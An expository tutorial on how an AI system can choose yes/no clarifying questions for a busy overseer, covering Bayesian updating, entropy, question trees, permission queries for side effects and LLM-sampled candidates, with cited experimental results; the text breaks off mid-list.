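# Choosing yes/no clarifying questions for a busy human overseer of an AI system

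## The task and its basic terms

An AI system that works on someone's behalf rarely gets complete instructions. The person leaves out a preference, takes a convention for granted, or forgets to mention something that must not change. The system can then guess or ask. The overseer is the person who can answer and whose wishes the system must follow. Choosing clarifying questions means deciding which to ask, in what order, and when to stop, given that each one takes up the overseer's time. The questions are all yes/no, so the overseer can answer each in one word, and they are simple enough to analyse exactly.

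Much of the mathematics comes from the game of twenty questions. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (Gill and Wu, 2010) points out that twenty yes/no answers could in principle tell apart 2<sup>20</sup> objects, a little over a million. Coding theory treats the game as equivalent to one of its own problems, because a string of answers that singles out an object is also a binary code for it. Safety research on unwanted side effects, the harm an AI system does to things its instructions don't cover, is more recent and dates back to at least 2016. Asking the overseer before acting is one remedy.

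The overseer's time is scarce partly because one person now often runs several agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 users at the 99th percentile inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over parallel agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents waiting for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day; the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Failing to ask can do more harm than asking, though. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

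Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to sort the reasons why Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That pattern seems sensible, but Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary and some of the stops may be badly timed.

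### Candidates and belief

Take the quarterly report again, and suppose two points are unclear: which quarters the overseer means, and whether the sales figures should be gross or net of returns. That makes four candidates, a candidate being one possible version of what the overseer wants. Exactly one is true. The system cannot tell which, but earlier reports give it some idea, and it expresses that idea as a probability for each candidate. Together these probabilities are its belief. With made-up numbers:

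| Candidate | Belief before asking | After "yes" to "Do you mean fiscal quarters?" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarters, gross | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fiscal quarters, net | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Calendar quarters, net | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Fiscal quarters, gross | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

The system gets from one column to another by Bayes' rule. For a candidate *c* and an answer *a*,

P(*c* | *a*) = P(*a* | *c*) × P(*c*) / P(*a*).

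Here P(*c*) is the candidate's old probability, P(*a* | *c*) is the chance of hearing that answer if the candidate is true, and P(*a*) is the chance of hearing it at all. If the overseer always answers correctly, P(*a* | *c*) can only be 1 or 0. The rule then amounts to what Marchesoni-Acland, Kherroubi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation*, describe as a renormalisation: strike out the candidates that contradict the answer, and divide the rest by their total. The two fiscal candidates hold 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 of the belief, so the chance of a "yes" is 0.40. After a "yes" they stand at 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. (Real overseers sometimes answer wrongly, in which case a contradicted candidate shrinks but does not vanish.)

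The question was about quarters, but the answer also changed the belief about returns. The "yes" raised the probability of "net" from 0.50 to 0.75, because in this example an overseer who thinks in fiscal quarters is more likely to want net figures. A system that kept separate probabilities for quarters and returns, with no link between them, would miss this and might then ask a question it hardly needed.

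### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. The formula is

H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*,

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and the result is in bits. An even chance has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A 90/10 chance has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, less than half as much, since one of the two outcomes is already a fair bet. Certainty has none. The four candidates for the report start with 1.85 bits, slightly below the 2 bits of four equally likely candidates, and the "yes" brings this down to 0.81.

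DeDeo (2017), in *Information Theory for Intelligent People*, suggests reading −log<sub>2</sub> *p* as the number of yes/no questions needed to reach a possibility of probability *p*. A possibility with probability 1/8 takes three questions, because halving 1 three times gives 1/8. Entropy is the average number of questions needed.

### Question plans

A question plan is a tree that gives the first question and then, for each possible answer, the next one, until the system can stop. Here are two plans for the report. The one on top goes topic by topic:

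```
Fiscal quarters?
├─ yes: Net of returns?
│       ├─ yes: fiscal, net           2 questions
│       └─ no:  fiscal, gross         2 questions
└─ no:  Net of returns?
        ├─ yes: calendar, net         2 questions
        └─ no:  calendar, gross       2 questions
```

The other guesses whole candidates, the likeliest first:

```
Calendar quarters and gross?
├─ yes: calendar, gross               1 question
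└─ no:  Fiscal quarters and net?
        ├─ yes: fiscal, net           2 questions
        └─ no:  Calendar quarters and net?
                ├─ yes: calendar, net 3 questions
                └─ no:  fiscal, gross 3 questions
```

A plan's average length is the sum of each candidate's probability times the number of questions that lead to it. Guessing takes an average of 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.9 questions, while going topic by topic always takes 2. The same sum, taken from any point in the tree, gives the expected remaining questions, which is the average number still to come before the system can stop. After a "no" to the opening guess, for instance, it is 1.5.

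No other plan for these four candidates averages fewer than 1.9 questions. Huffman's algorithm, a standard way of building short codes, finds the best plan from the bottom up. It joins the two least likely candidates under one question, treats the pair as a single candidate with their combined probability, and repeats until one question at the top covers all the candidates. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) explains that a plan that identifies the true candidate needs at least H questions on average, where H is the entropy, and that the best plan needs fewer than H + 1. In the report example H is 1.85, so 1.9 is close to the minimum. The best plan may call for questions about odd groupings of candidates, which would be very strange to ask a person. Dagan and colleagues prove that the average can still be kept to at most H + 1 with the candidates in any fixed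 order and only two kinds of question, "does it come before this one?" and "is it this one?".

The average number of questions also depends on whether the system must hear an explicit "yes" to its exact reading before it acts, as players must in the parlour game. If so, a reading that it would otherwise reach through a final "no" takes one more question. Under this rule, guessing one reading at a time averages 2.0 questions. Going topic by topic averages 2.5 as drawn above, or 2.3 if the system, once it knows that the overseer means calendar quarters, asks about gross figures, which are likelier in that case. Gill and Wu prove that with four candidates and this rule, guessing one at a time is never worse, whatever the probabilities.

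### Three goals

"Ask few questions" can mean at least three things, and a plan that does well by one standard may do badly by another. Of the two plans for the report, guessing has the better average, 1.9 questions against 2, but it can require 3 questions, while the topic-by-topic plan never requires more than 2.

The difference is trivial there, but it can be large. Suppose there are sixteen candidates, the likeliest with a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, with the last two equal. Guessing in order of likelihood takes just under 2 questions on average but can take 15, while splitting the list in half each time always takes 4. Saettler, Laber and Cicalese (2014), in *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems*, note that when the probabilities are very uneven, the plan with the best average can have a worst case exponentially larger than necessary.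 They also give a practical reason to consider the worst case, which is that the probabilities are usually estimates and may be wrong. If the system has misjudged its overseer, a plan's actual average may differ from the calculated one, but its worst case stays the same.

Their compromise follows the best-on-average plan up to a set budget of questions, then switches to the best worst-case plan for the remaining candidates. With the sixteen candidates and a budget of 4, the system makes three guesses and, if all fail, starts halving the remaining thirteen instead of making a fourth guess. The worst case falls from 15 questions to 7, and the average rises only to about 2.25. In general, when all questions count equally toward the budget and the budget equals the best possible worst case, Saettler and colleagues guarantee a worst case at most twice the best possible and an average at most five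 thirds of the best possible.

Neither method of counting questions measures how long the overseer spends on them. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues note that, under their own way of counting, a person who says "yes" to "are these three items all positive?" has given one answer but had to look at three items. To estimate the time different questions take, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, fitted response times from crowdsourced volunteers who judged whether words were positive or negative. They then used simulated annotators to count how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time in the last column.

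| Type of question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | about 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | about 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | about 55 minutes |

Ranking words needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word takes less of the person's time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore also choose questions by dividing the expected drop in uncertainty by the expected answering time. Word sentiment is very different from an overseer's wishes, so the specific times will not carry over. For overseers too, though, the type of question that needs the fewest answers is probably not always the one that takes the least time.

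Questions burden the person through interruption as well as the time spent answering. Wang and colleagues assign one penalty for interrupting the person with a question and a separate one for the answer. If an agent sends a question, finds the information in old records and withdraws the question before the person gets to it, the interruption penalty still applies. For yes/no questions that all take about the same time to answer, asking fewer on average means less time spent answering on average, and the average is the usual target in this field.

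### The permissions example

A small case adapted from Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, brings these terms together. A robot has to reach a switch and turn it off. It can take either of two routes, and on both it would have to change things that the overseer never mentioned: open a door, say, or push a box aside, or dirty a carpet. The overseer may mind some of these changes and not others. Each possible change needs a permission, and there are four:

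- Route A needs permissions 1 and 2.
- Route B needs permissions 1 and 3.
- Permission 4 lies on neither route.

A candidate specifies whether the overseer would grant each of the four permissions, so there are sixteen candidates. The robot starts with a probability that the overseer would grant each permission. It treats the permissions as independent, so an answer about one doesn't change its probabilities for the others, unlike in the report example. Each question asks about a single permission, and we assume for now that every answer is correct.

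The robot may not change anything until it knows it has permission, and an unanswered question counts as a refusal. The task also requires it to reach the switch if it can do so safely, because otherwise it could satisfy the first rule by standing still forever. At the start it knows of no allowed route, so it has to ask.

The robot can stop asking questions at either of two points. If it learns that the overseer grants permission 1 and at least one of permissions 2 and 3, it takes an allowed route. If it learns that the overseer refuses permission 1, or refuses both 2 and 3, no allowed route exists, and the robot reports that it cannot safely do the job. The goal is to reach one of these points with the fewest questions on average. Zhang and colleagues pursue it by estimating how many questions would remain after each choice of question.

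The robot only has to find out whether it has a route it may take, not which of the sixteen candidates is true. It can finish without learning about permission 4, and a single refusal can settle the question while most of the candidates are still possible. The entropy of the sixteen candidates is therefore no longer a lower bound on the number of questions, because that bound applies to plans that identify the true candidate.

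## Listing what is unclear and drafting the questions

The robot in the permissions example starts with a ready-made list of four permissions. A real system has to draw up its own list, and do it well, because a question can only distinguish between candidates that are on the list.

### Finding the relevant permissions

In a planning problem, the system can work out from its own plans which permissions matter. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) demonstrate this in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, using a larger version of the robot's task. The robot must turn off a switch as quickly as the overseer's wishes allow. The quickest path crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other paths lead through a room full of boxes to door 2, which is closed. The robot can cross that room fastest by pushing box 1 aside, more slowly by pushing box 2 aside, and most slowly by walking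 around all the boxes. The building also has a third box and a third door.

The algorithm builds the list by imagining refusals:

1. Suppose the overseer permits everything. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. Suppose the overseer refuses the carpet. The best plan now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both go on the list.
3. Suppose the overseer refuses the carpet and box 1. The best plan moves box 2, which joins the list.
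4. Suppose the overseer refuses the carpet and both boxes. The robot walks around the boxes and opens door 2, which is already on the list.

The algorithm stops once it has covered every combination of refusals from the list and nothing new turns up. The carpet, boxes 1 and 2, and door 2 are the relevant features, because the best plan would change each of them under at least one possible set of answers. Box 3 and door 3 never get onto the list. Four permissions allow sixteen combinations of refusals, but the algorithm can skip planning for eleven of them. If the best plan under a few refusals doesn't touch anything in a longer list that includes them, it is still the best plan.

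In the permissions example, permission 4 is on neither route, so it can be dropped, which cuts the candidates from sixteen to eight. This assumes the permissions are independent. Both routes depend on permission 1, so if an overseer who refuses permission 4 were also more likely to refuse permission 1, an answer about 4 would change the odds for both routes, and the question might be worth keeping.

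Relevance also depends on the goal. Moving a box only shortens the journey, so a robot that only needs an allowed route could leave both boxes off its list of what is unclear. It can walk around them if it is allowed to open door 2.

In the worst case, the number of planning runs doubles with every relevant permission. For a building with 40 carpets, Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the search after five seconds and choose questions from a list that may be incomplete. The robot still solves the whole planning problem to check whether an allowed route exists, so a gap in the list can make it ask extra questions but can't make it wrongly report that the job is impossible.

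### Sampling candidates with a language model

Nobody can enumerate every possible report or computer program in this way. A language model can, however, write a sample of results that the overseer might have in mind, and each of these can serve as a candidate. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, build a procedure on this idea. One of their programming tasks asks for a function that removes from a list of numbers all elements that occur more than once. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, should it return 4, 3, 5 or only 3? With invented counts, the procedure runs as follows:

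1. The model writes a set of candidates that fit the instructions so far, here 20 programs.
2. It drafts several questions, such as "Should 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 give 3?" and "Should 1, 2, 3 give 1, 2, 3?"
3. The system finds the answer that each candidate implies. It can run the programs; for candidates that it can't run, the model answers.
4. It scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the candidates. If eleven programs return 3 for the first question and nine return something else, the answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. If all twenty programs agree on the second, the entropy is zero and the question is useless.
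5. It puts the best question to the overseer.
6. It adds the answer to the task description and starts again, with candidates that satisfy the new requirement as well.

The procedure is based on a guess by Kobalczyk and colleagues that language models have seen few clarifying questions in training and are better at writing solutions than at judging which question would distinguish between those solutions.

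They tested this first on a ten-question version of twenty questions, with 15 animals to guess and another language model giving the answers. At each turn the guessing model listed 20 animals and drafted five questions. To measure progress, the researchers had it name ten animals and rank them by likelihood. The correct animal scored 10 at the top of the ranking and 0 if it was absent. These are the average scores after ten questions:

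| How the system gets its question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Model writes five and picks one | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Most even split, all candidates equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Most even split, candidates weighted by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Splitting equally weighted candidates won with all three models, though with GPT-4o mini it barely beat letting the model pick.

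The second test used programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder APPS, with up to four questions per task. A yes/no question proposed a test case for the overseer to confirm or reject. An open question gave an input and asked for the correct output. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions. "Direct" means the model simply wrote the question, and "selected" means the system chose the draft with the most even split out of five.

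| Model and benchmark | Before asking | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, selected | Open, direct | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Selection helped in every row, by between less than 1 point and 15 points. The rise from the "before" column is harder to interpret, because worked examples help a model write correct code even when the task is already clear. The answers also came from running a correct program, so they were never wrong and took up nobody's time.

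All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. Listing and checking candidates also takes many calls to the model. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead trained two small models to ask good questions directly. They sampled candidates mainly during training, to work out how much to reward each question. In twenty questions, training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate. Running it cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as running BED-LLM, which lists candidates afresh at every turn. With the larger model, BED-LLM did worse on animals than the untrained model did by simply asking questions.

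### Why the sampled candidates count equally

Kobalczyk and colleagues ignore the model's own probabilities because those reflect what people in general tend to want, and a particular overseer may want something else. Whether a candidate meets the stated requirements doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so they keep every candidate that does and weight them equally. The bottom row of the animal table, where using the model's probabilities made the results worse, supports this choice.

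Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *BED-LLM*. They asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and most of its responses were one of a handful of names, including Vincent van Gogh. Their method also weights candidates equally after removing duplicates.

Giving every reading equal weight ignores what the system knows about which readings are more likely. In the quarterly report example, guessing the most likely reading first took 1.9 questions on average. A system that gave each reading a probability of 0.25 would expect guessing to take 2.25 questions, so it would go topic by topic instead, which takes 2. The loss is only a tenth of a question here, but it grows when one reading is far more likely than the rest. If the system has a good record of what this overseer has wanted before, it should probably use that record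 to set the weights.

Weighting each sample equally also doesn't weight each reading equally. If 12 of the 20 programs keep one copy of each number, that reading gets 60% of the belief, even if the code is different in all 12. Choudhury and colleagues suggest comparing programs by their output instead of their code, so that differently written programs with the same behaviour count as one.

Variety has to come from the sampling itself. Kobalczyk and colleagues asked for a "diverse, and representative" set of animals and used the average information score of 330 questions to measure how well the samples were spread. The request raised the average from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals but made little difference with thirty (0.60 against 0.58).

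### Drafting the questions

The model can draft questions from the conversation alone, or it can first look at the candidates and try to write questions that split the list roughly in half. Choudhury and colleagues found the second method effective when the target was a definite thing, such as an animal, but less effective for film tastes, which overlap. This method may also produce questions that fit the sampled list too closely.

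The order of the questions also matters. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to ask general questions before specific ones, for example about a favourite genre before a particular artist. To create the training data, one model takes a complete user profile, removes details step by step, starting with the most specific, and writes a question that would recover each one. The questioner then learns to ask these questions in reverse order.

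### Yes/no or open questions

A yes/no question is easy to answer but yields at most 1 bit of information, while a question with four equally likely answers yields 2 bits. In principle, a single question could resolve all the uncertainty by listing every candidate and asking which is right. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this because the overseer would have to examine every candidate. They favour questions with few possible answers that divide the candidates evenly.

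*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against limiting a model to yes/no questions. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had up to 50 questions to identify each of 858 everyday objects, with no list of objects to choose from. It succeeded 32.1% of the time when restricted to yes/no questions and 39.4% when free to ask anything. Hutson and colleagues explain the difference with the example of material. "What is it made of?" gets a useful answer for any object, while "Is it metal?" helps much less if the answer is "no".

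The gap of seven points understates how much open questions can help, because only 5.9% of the questions were open when the model could choose which kind to ask. When the researchers required it to ask open questions, except when guessing the object directly, the success rate rose to 97.4%. Successful games then took 8.3 questions on average, compared with 25.0 when the model could ask only yes/no questions.

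The form of the questions was only part of the problem. The model also often asked strings of nearly identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row, without restricting their form, raised success from 39.4% to 80.0%. Unlike "Is it metal?", a yes/no question that splits the possibilities evenly rules out half of them with either answer.

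The answers in this experiment came from a language model, so describing an object took up nobody's time, whereas a busy overseer has to write the reply. On the averages above, open questions would save the overseer time only if an open answer took less than about three times as long as a yes or no. Those averages also make yes/no questions look better than they were, because they leave out the many yes/no games that failed. The programming results suggest a smaller advantage for open questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, well-chosen yes/no questions did as well as well-chosen open ones on HumanEval, while open questions were ahead by 6 to 12 points on APPS. Yes/no questions seem a sensible default when the system has a good list of candidates, but an open question can be worth the extra effort when it doesn't.

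### When the true candidate is missing

Suppose the overseer of the quarterly report wants three-month periods counted back from today, not calendar or fiscal quarters. The system considers only its four readings and asks about them one at a time. After three "no" answers, it treats the fourth (fiscal quarters and gross figures) as certain and goes ahead with the wrong report.

A "none of these" candidate guards against this. Give it 5% of the belief at the start and scale the other four down to fit. It predicts "no" to every guess at a specific reading, so it gains ground with each refusal:

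| Belief | Start | After one "no" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal and gross, without a "none of these" candidate | 10% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Fiscal and gross, with one | 9.5% | 15% | 28% | 66% |
| None of these | 5% | 8% | 15% | 34% |

At 34%, the system has good reason to check the last reading before acting on it. If the overseer rejects that one too, only "none of these" is left, and the system should ask an open question about which quarters the overseer means. The starting share for "none of these" is a judgement, best based on how often this overseer's wishes have fallen outside the list before.

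Without such a candidate, the clearest sign of a gap is that the answers rule out all or nearly all of the list. When too few candidates survive, Hartmann and colleagues generate new ones, in up to three rounds. This helps if the first sample missed the right candidate by chance, but it helps less if the model keeps generating the same candidates, in which case an open question works better. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests how well language models interview people about what they need from software, offers some support for this. Exploratory questions uncovered unstated requirements more often than clarification questions did, though partly because the models were poor at asking precise clarification questions.

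The system can also discard the true candidate by mistake. If the model incorrectly labels the platypus as not laying eggs, a "yes" to "Does it lay eggs?" removes the platypus from the list. Choudhury and colleagues therefore reject a candidate only if it makes one of the overseer's answers sufficiently unlikely.

An agent may be unable to detect a gap in its own model while planning. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model of the task leaves out that side effect. Searching its plans for relevant permissions would not reveal the problem. The agent finds out afterwards, when someone complains, and one proposed remedy is to learn from such feedback.

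Overseers may not catch the mistake in the finished work either. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and planted violations of stated requirements in some of the assistant's recommendations. The half who first answered two clarifying questions spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. People missed these faults even though they had the requirements in front of them, so they would probably overlook a violation of an unwritten wish even more easily.

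### When the probabilities are wrong

A system is well calibrated if the things it gives a 90% probability turn out true about 90% of the time. Overconfidence makes a system skip useful questions. If it is 90% sure that the overseer wants gross figures, it would calculate that asking provides only 0.469 bits of information. If it is right only half the time in such cases, asking would actually provide a full bit.

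The system can check its calibration by recording the probability it gives to "yes" before each question and later comparing these probabilities with the answers. If its 90% predictions come true 70% of the time, it should treat them as 70%. This takes many answers, and a system with a new overseer has few, which is another reason to use roughly equal weights at first.

Some of the candidates a model proposes obviously contradict earlier answers. After learning that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o mini still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. Choudhury and colleagues have the model check every candidate against every earlier answer. With GPT-4o as the questioner, their full method identified 93% of animals and 86% of celebrities, compared with 25% and 52% when it used the model's raw guesses instead of the checked and equally weighted list.

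### When the overseer does not understand the question

Zhang and colleagues assume that the overseer understands what each permission refers to. This is reasonable for carpets and boxes, but the overseer may not understand a question about a software setting. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their calculations for simplicity.

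A system can catch some bad questions before it asks them. For each candidate wish the overseer might have, the model estimates how an overseer with exactly that wish would answer. If the answer is still close to 50/50 for most candidates, the question is vague or irrelevant. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of trying to identify a famous person by asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal. In their illustration, the answer has 0.89 bits of entropy, and 0.88 bits would remain even if the system knew who the person was.

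Other misunderstandings appear only in the reply, as an "I don't know", a question in return, or an answer that clashes with earlier ones. The system should accept "I don't know" as a reply and normally leave its belief unchanged. It can then ask about a concrete result. For example, "Should 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 give 3?" is easier to answer than a question about how the function handles duplicates. A clash is harder to diagnose because either a missing candidate or a slip by the overseer can cause it. Asking the question again in different words, and allowing "neither" as an answer, helps to identify the cause.

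## Choosing questions by uncertainty

Once a system has a list of candidates and some draft questions, it has to pick a question to ask. A natural rule is to ask about whatever it is least sure of. This takes little arithmetic and often works well, but the system may be least sure of something that makes no difference to the task.

### Scoring a question

Answer uncertainty is the entropy of the answer the system expects. Let *y* be the chance of a "yes", which is the sum of P(*c*) × P(yes | *c*) over all candidates. Then

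H(A) = −*y* log<sub>2</sub> *y* − (1 − *y*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *y*).

Expected information gain measures how much the answer will help with some unknown X. It is the entropy of X now, minus the average entropy of X after the answer:

gain = H(X) − [*y* × H(X | yes) + (1 − *y*) × H(X | no)].

Suppose first that X is C, the true candidate. The combined uncertainty about the candidate and the answer is the same whichever of them the system learns first:

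H(C) + H(A | C) = H(A) + H(C | A).

Here H(A | C) is the entropy the answer still has, on average, once the system knows the candidate. H(C | A) is the average in square brackets above. Rearranging gives

gain = H(C) − H(C | A) = H(A) − H(A | C).

If each candidate determines the answer, H(A | C) is zero and the gain equals the uncertainty about the answer. For a yes/no question, this peaks at 1 bit when *y* is 1/2. The best question therefore splits the probability, not the number of candidates, most evenly between yes and no (the even-split rule).

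In the quarterly report example, "Fiscal quarters?" has a 0.40 chance of a "yes", so its answer uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Subtracting the average uncertainty left after the answer from the starting uncertainty gives the same figure. The belief starts with 1.85 bits of uncertainty, a "yes" leaves 0.81 and a "no" leaves 0.92, so the average afterwards is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.88, and 1.85 − 0.88 = 0.97. "Net of returns?" splits the belief exactly in half, so its answer uncertainty is 1 bit and the rule ranks it first.

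A yes/no question's expected information falls slowly at first as the odds move away from 50/50. A 60/40 split still yields 0.97 bits, 70/30 yields 0.88 and 80/20 yields 0.72. A system therefore loses little by choosing a slightly uneven question that the overseer will find easier.

This is a greedy choice, meaning the system picks the question that scores best now without planning later ones. It can miss the best plan. For the report, starting with "Net of returns?" always takes 2 questions, while the best plan averages 1.9.

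The two scores differ when a candidate does not determine the answer, for example because the overseer would have to guess. In the illustration by Choudhury and colleagues that included the question about thrash and death metal, "Is this person European?" has an answer uncertainty of 0.97 bits and a gain of 0.80 bits, while "Is this person an artist?" has an uncertainty of 0.56 bits and a gain of only 0.15.

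They also compared the scores in games of twenty questions with 100 targets in each category. The table shows the percentage of targets identified, averaged over six language models:

| How the system chooses | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| Answer uncertainty | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| Most even split, treating every answer as definite | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
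| Model picks from the same drafts | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| Model writes one question | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 |

Expected information gain came first with every model in every category. Subtracting H(A | C) requires no extra estimates, because both terms use the same estimates of how each candidate would answer. In the fourth row, the model was given the same drafts and told to pick the most informative, but it did far worse than the calculation, which is a reason not to leave the choice to the model. On film tastes, where people's answers are harder to predict, choosing by answer uncertainty was no better than letting the model write its own questions.

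### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

So far, the unknown has been which candidate is true. That is the wrong unknown to use in the permissions example. Suppose the robot gives permissions 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. (The first three values come from an example by Zhang and colleagues; the fourth is made up.) The answer uncertainty is 0.47 bits for each of permissions 1 to 3 and 1 bit for permission 4. A robot that follows the even-split rule therefore asks about permission 4, which lies on neither route.

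The formula is working correctly here. Each of the sixteen candidates specifies an answer about permission 4, so learning that answer removes a bit of uncertainty about which candidate is true, even though the robot has no use for the answer.

What the robot needs to know is whether an allowed route exists, which takes permission 1 and at least one of permissions 2 and 3. The chance of getting at least one of those two is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the chance of an allowed route is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. The entropy of a 17.1/82.9 chance is 0.660 bits. The robot can now work out how each answer would change that chance:

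| Question about | Chance of "yes" | Answer uncertainty | Chance of a route after "yes" | Chance of a route after "no" | Gain about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Permission 2 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Permission 3 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Permission 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0 |

The last column comes from the gain formula, with the entropies of the chances in the two columns before it:

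- Permission 1: 0.660 − (0.9 × 0.701 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.03
- Permission 2: 0.660 − (0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.436) = 0.22
- Permission 4: 0.660 − (0.5 × 0.660 + 0.5 × 0.660) = 0

The robot should therefore ask about permission 2 or, equally well, permission 3. Permission 1 scores low, even though both routes depend on it, because the robot already expects a "yes" and that answer would not resolve the main doubt. A "yes" would even raise the entropy slightly, from 0.660 to 0.701, because the chance of a route would move a little closer to 50%. A single answer can raise the entropy in this way, but the average entropy over both possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is never higher than the entropy before asking.

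If the overseer refuses permission 2, the same calculation gives 0.39 bits for permission 3 and 0.01 bits for permission 1. The questioning ends if the overseer refuses a second time, which happens 81% of the time. In this example, asking in this order also takes the fewest questions on average.

The search for relevant permissions would delete permission 4 from the list, but that solves only part of the problem. The other three permissions tie at 0.47 bits, so a robot choosing by answer uncertainty has no reason to prefer permission 2. If the probability for permission 1 were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the robot would ask about permission 1 first, even though it would still gain more information about the route by asking about permission 2 (0.20 bits, compared with 0.04).

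The quarterly report can go wrong in the same way. If the overseer is happy to have gross and net figures side by side, the system only needs to know which quarters to use. "Net of returns?" had the top score of 1 bit, but it provides only 0.12 bits about the quarters, and only because the two points are linked. "Fiscal quarters?" still provides 0.97 bits, so it is now clearly the better question.

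### Learning preferences only as far as they change behaviour

The same problem arose in research on reward learning. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, and a robot can learn one by showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. A leading method picks the pair with the greatest expected information gain about the formula's parameters, such as the weight of each feature. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes questions, because many sets of parameters lead to the same behaviour and the robot doesn't need to tell them apart.

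Wilde, Kulić and Smith had made a similar observation in 2020, but their remedy requires the robot to compute the best behaviour for any formula it considers. Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. The robot then works as follows:

1. It takes a possible question and imagines each answer in turn.
2. It updates its belief as if it had heard that answer.
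3. It draws pairs of reward functions from the updated belief and measures how well they agree.
4. It averages over the answers and asks the question that leads to the most agreement.

The robot can skip the remaining questions once all the reward functions it still considers plausible would lead to the same behaviour.

The method also applies to the permissions example if two candidates count as agreeing when a route exists under both or under neither. At the start, two candidates drawn at random agree with probability 0.171² + 0.829² = 0.72. Asking about permission 2 raises the expected probability to 0.83. Asking about permission 1 raises it by less than 0.01, and asking about permission 4 leaves it unchanged. The robot again asks about permission 2 or 3, although this calculation doesn't use entropy.

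Ellis and colleagues tried three definitions of agreement: predicting the same answers to comparisons, ranking behaviours similarly, and a standard distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best behaviour. In each experiment the robot asked its questions in one setting and used what it had learned in another:

- In a synthetic test with 15 features, ten of the features followed a different distribution in the second setting.
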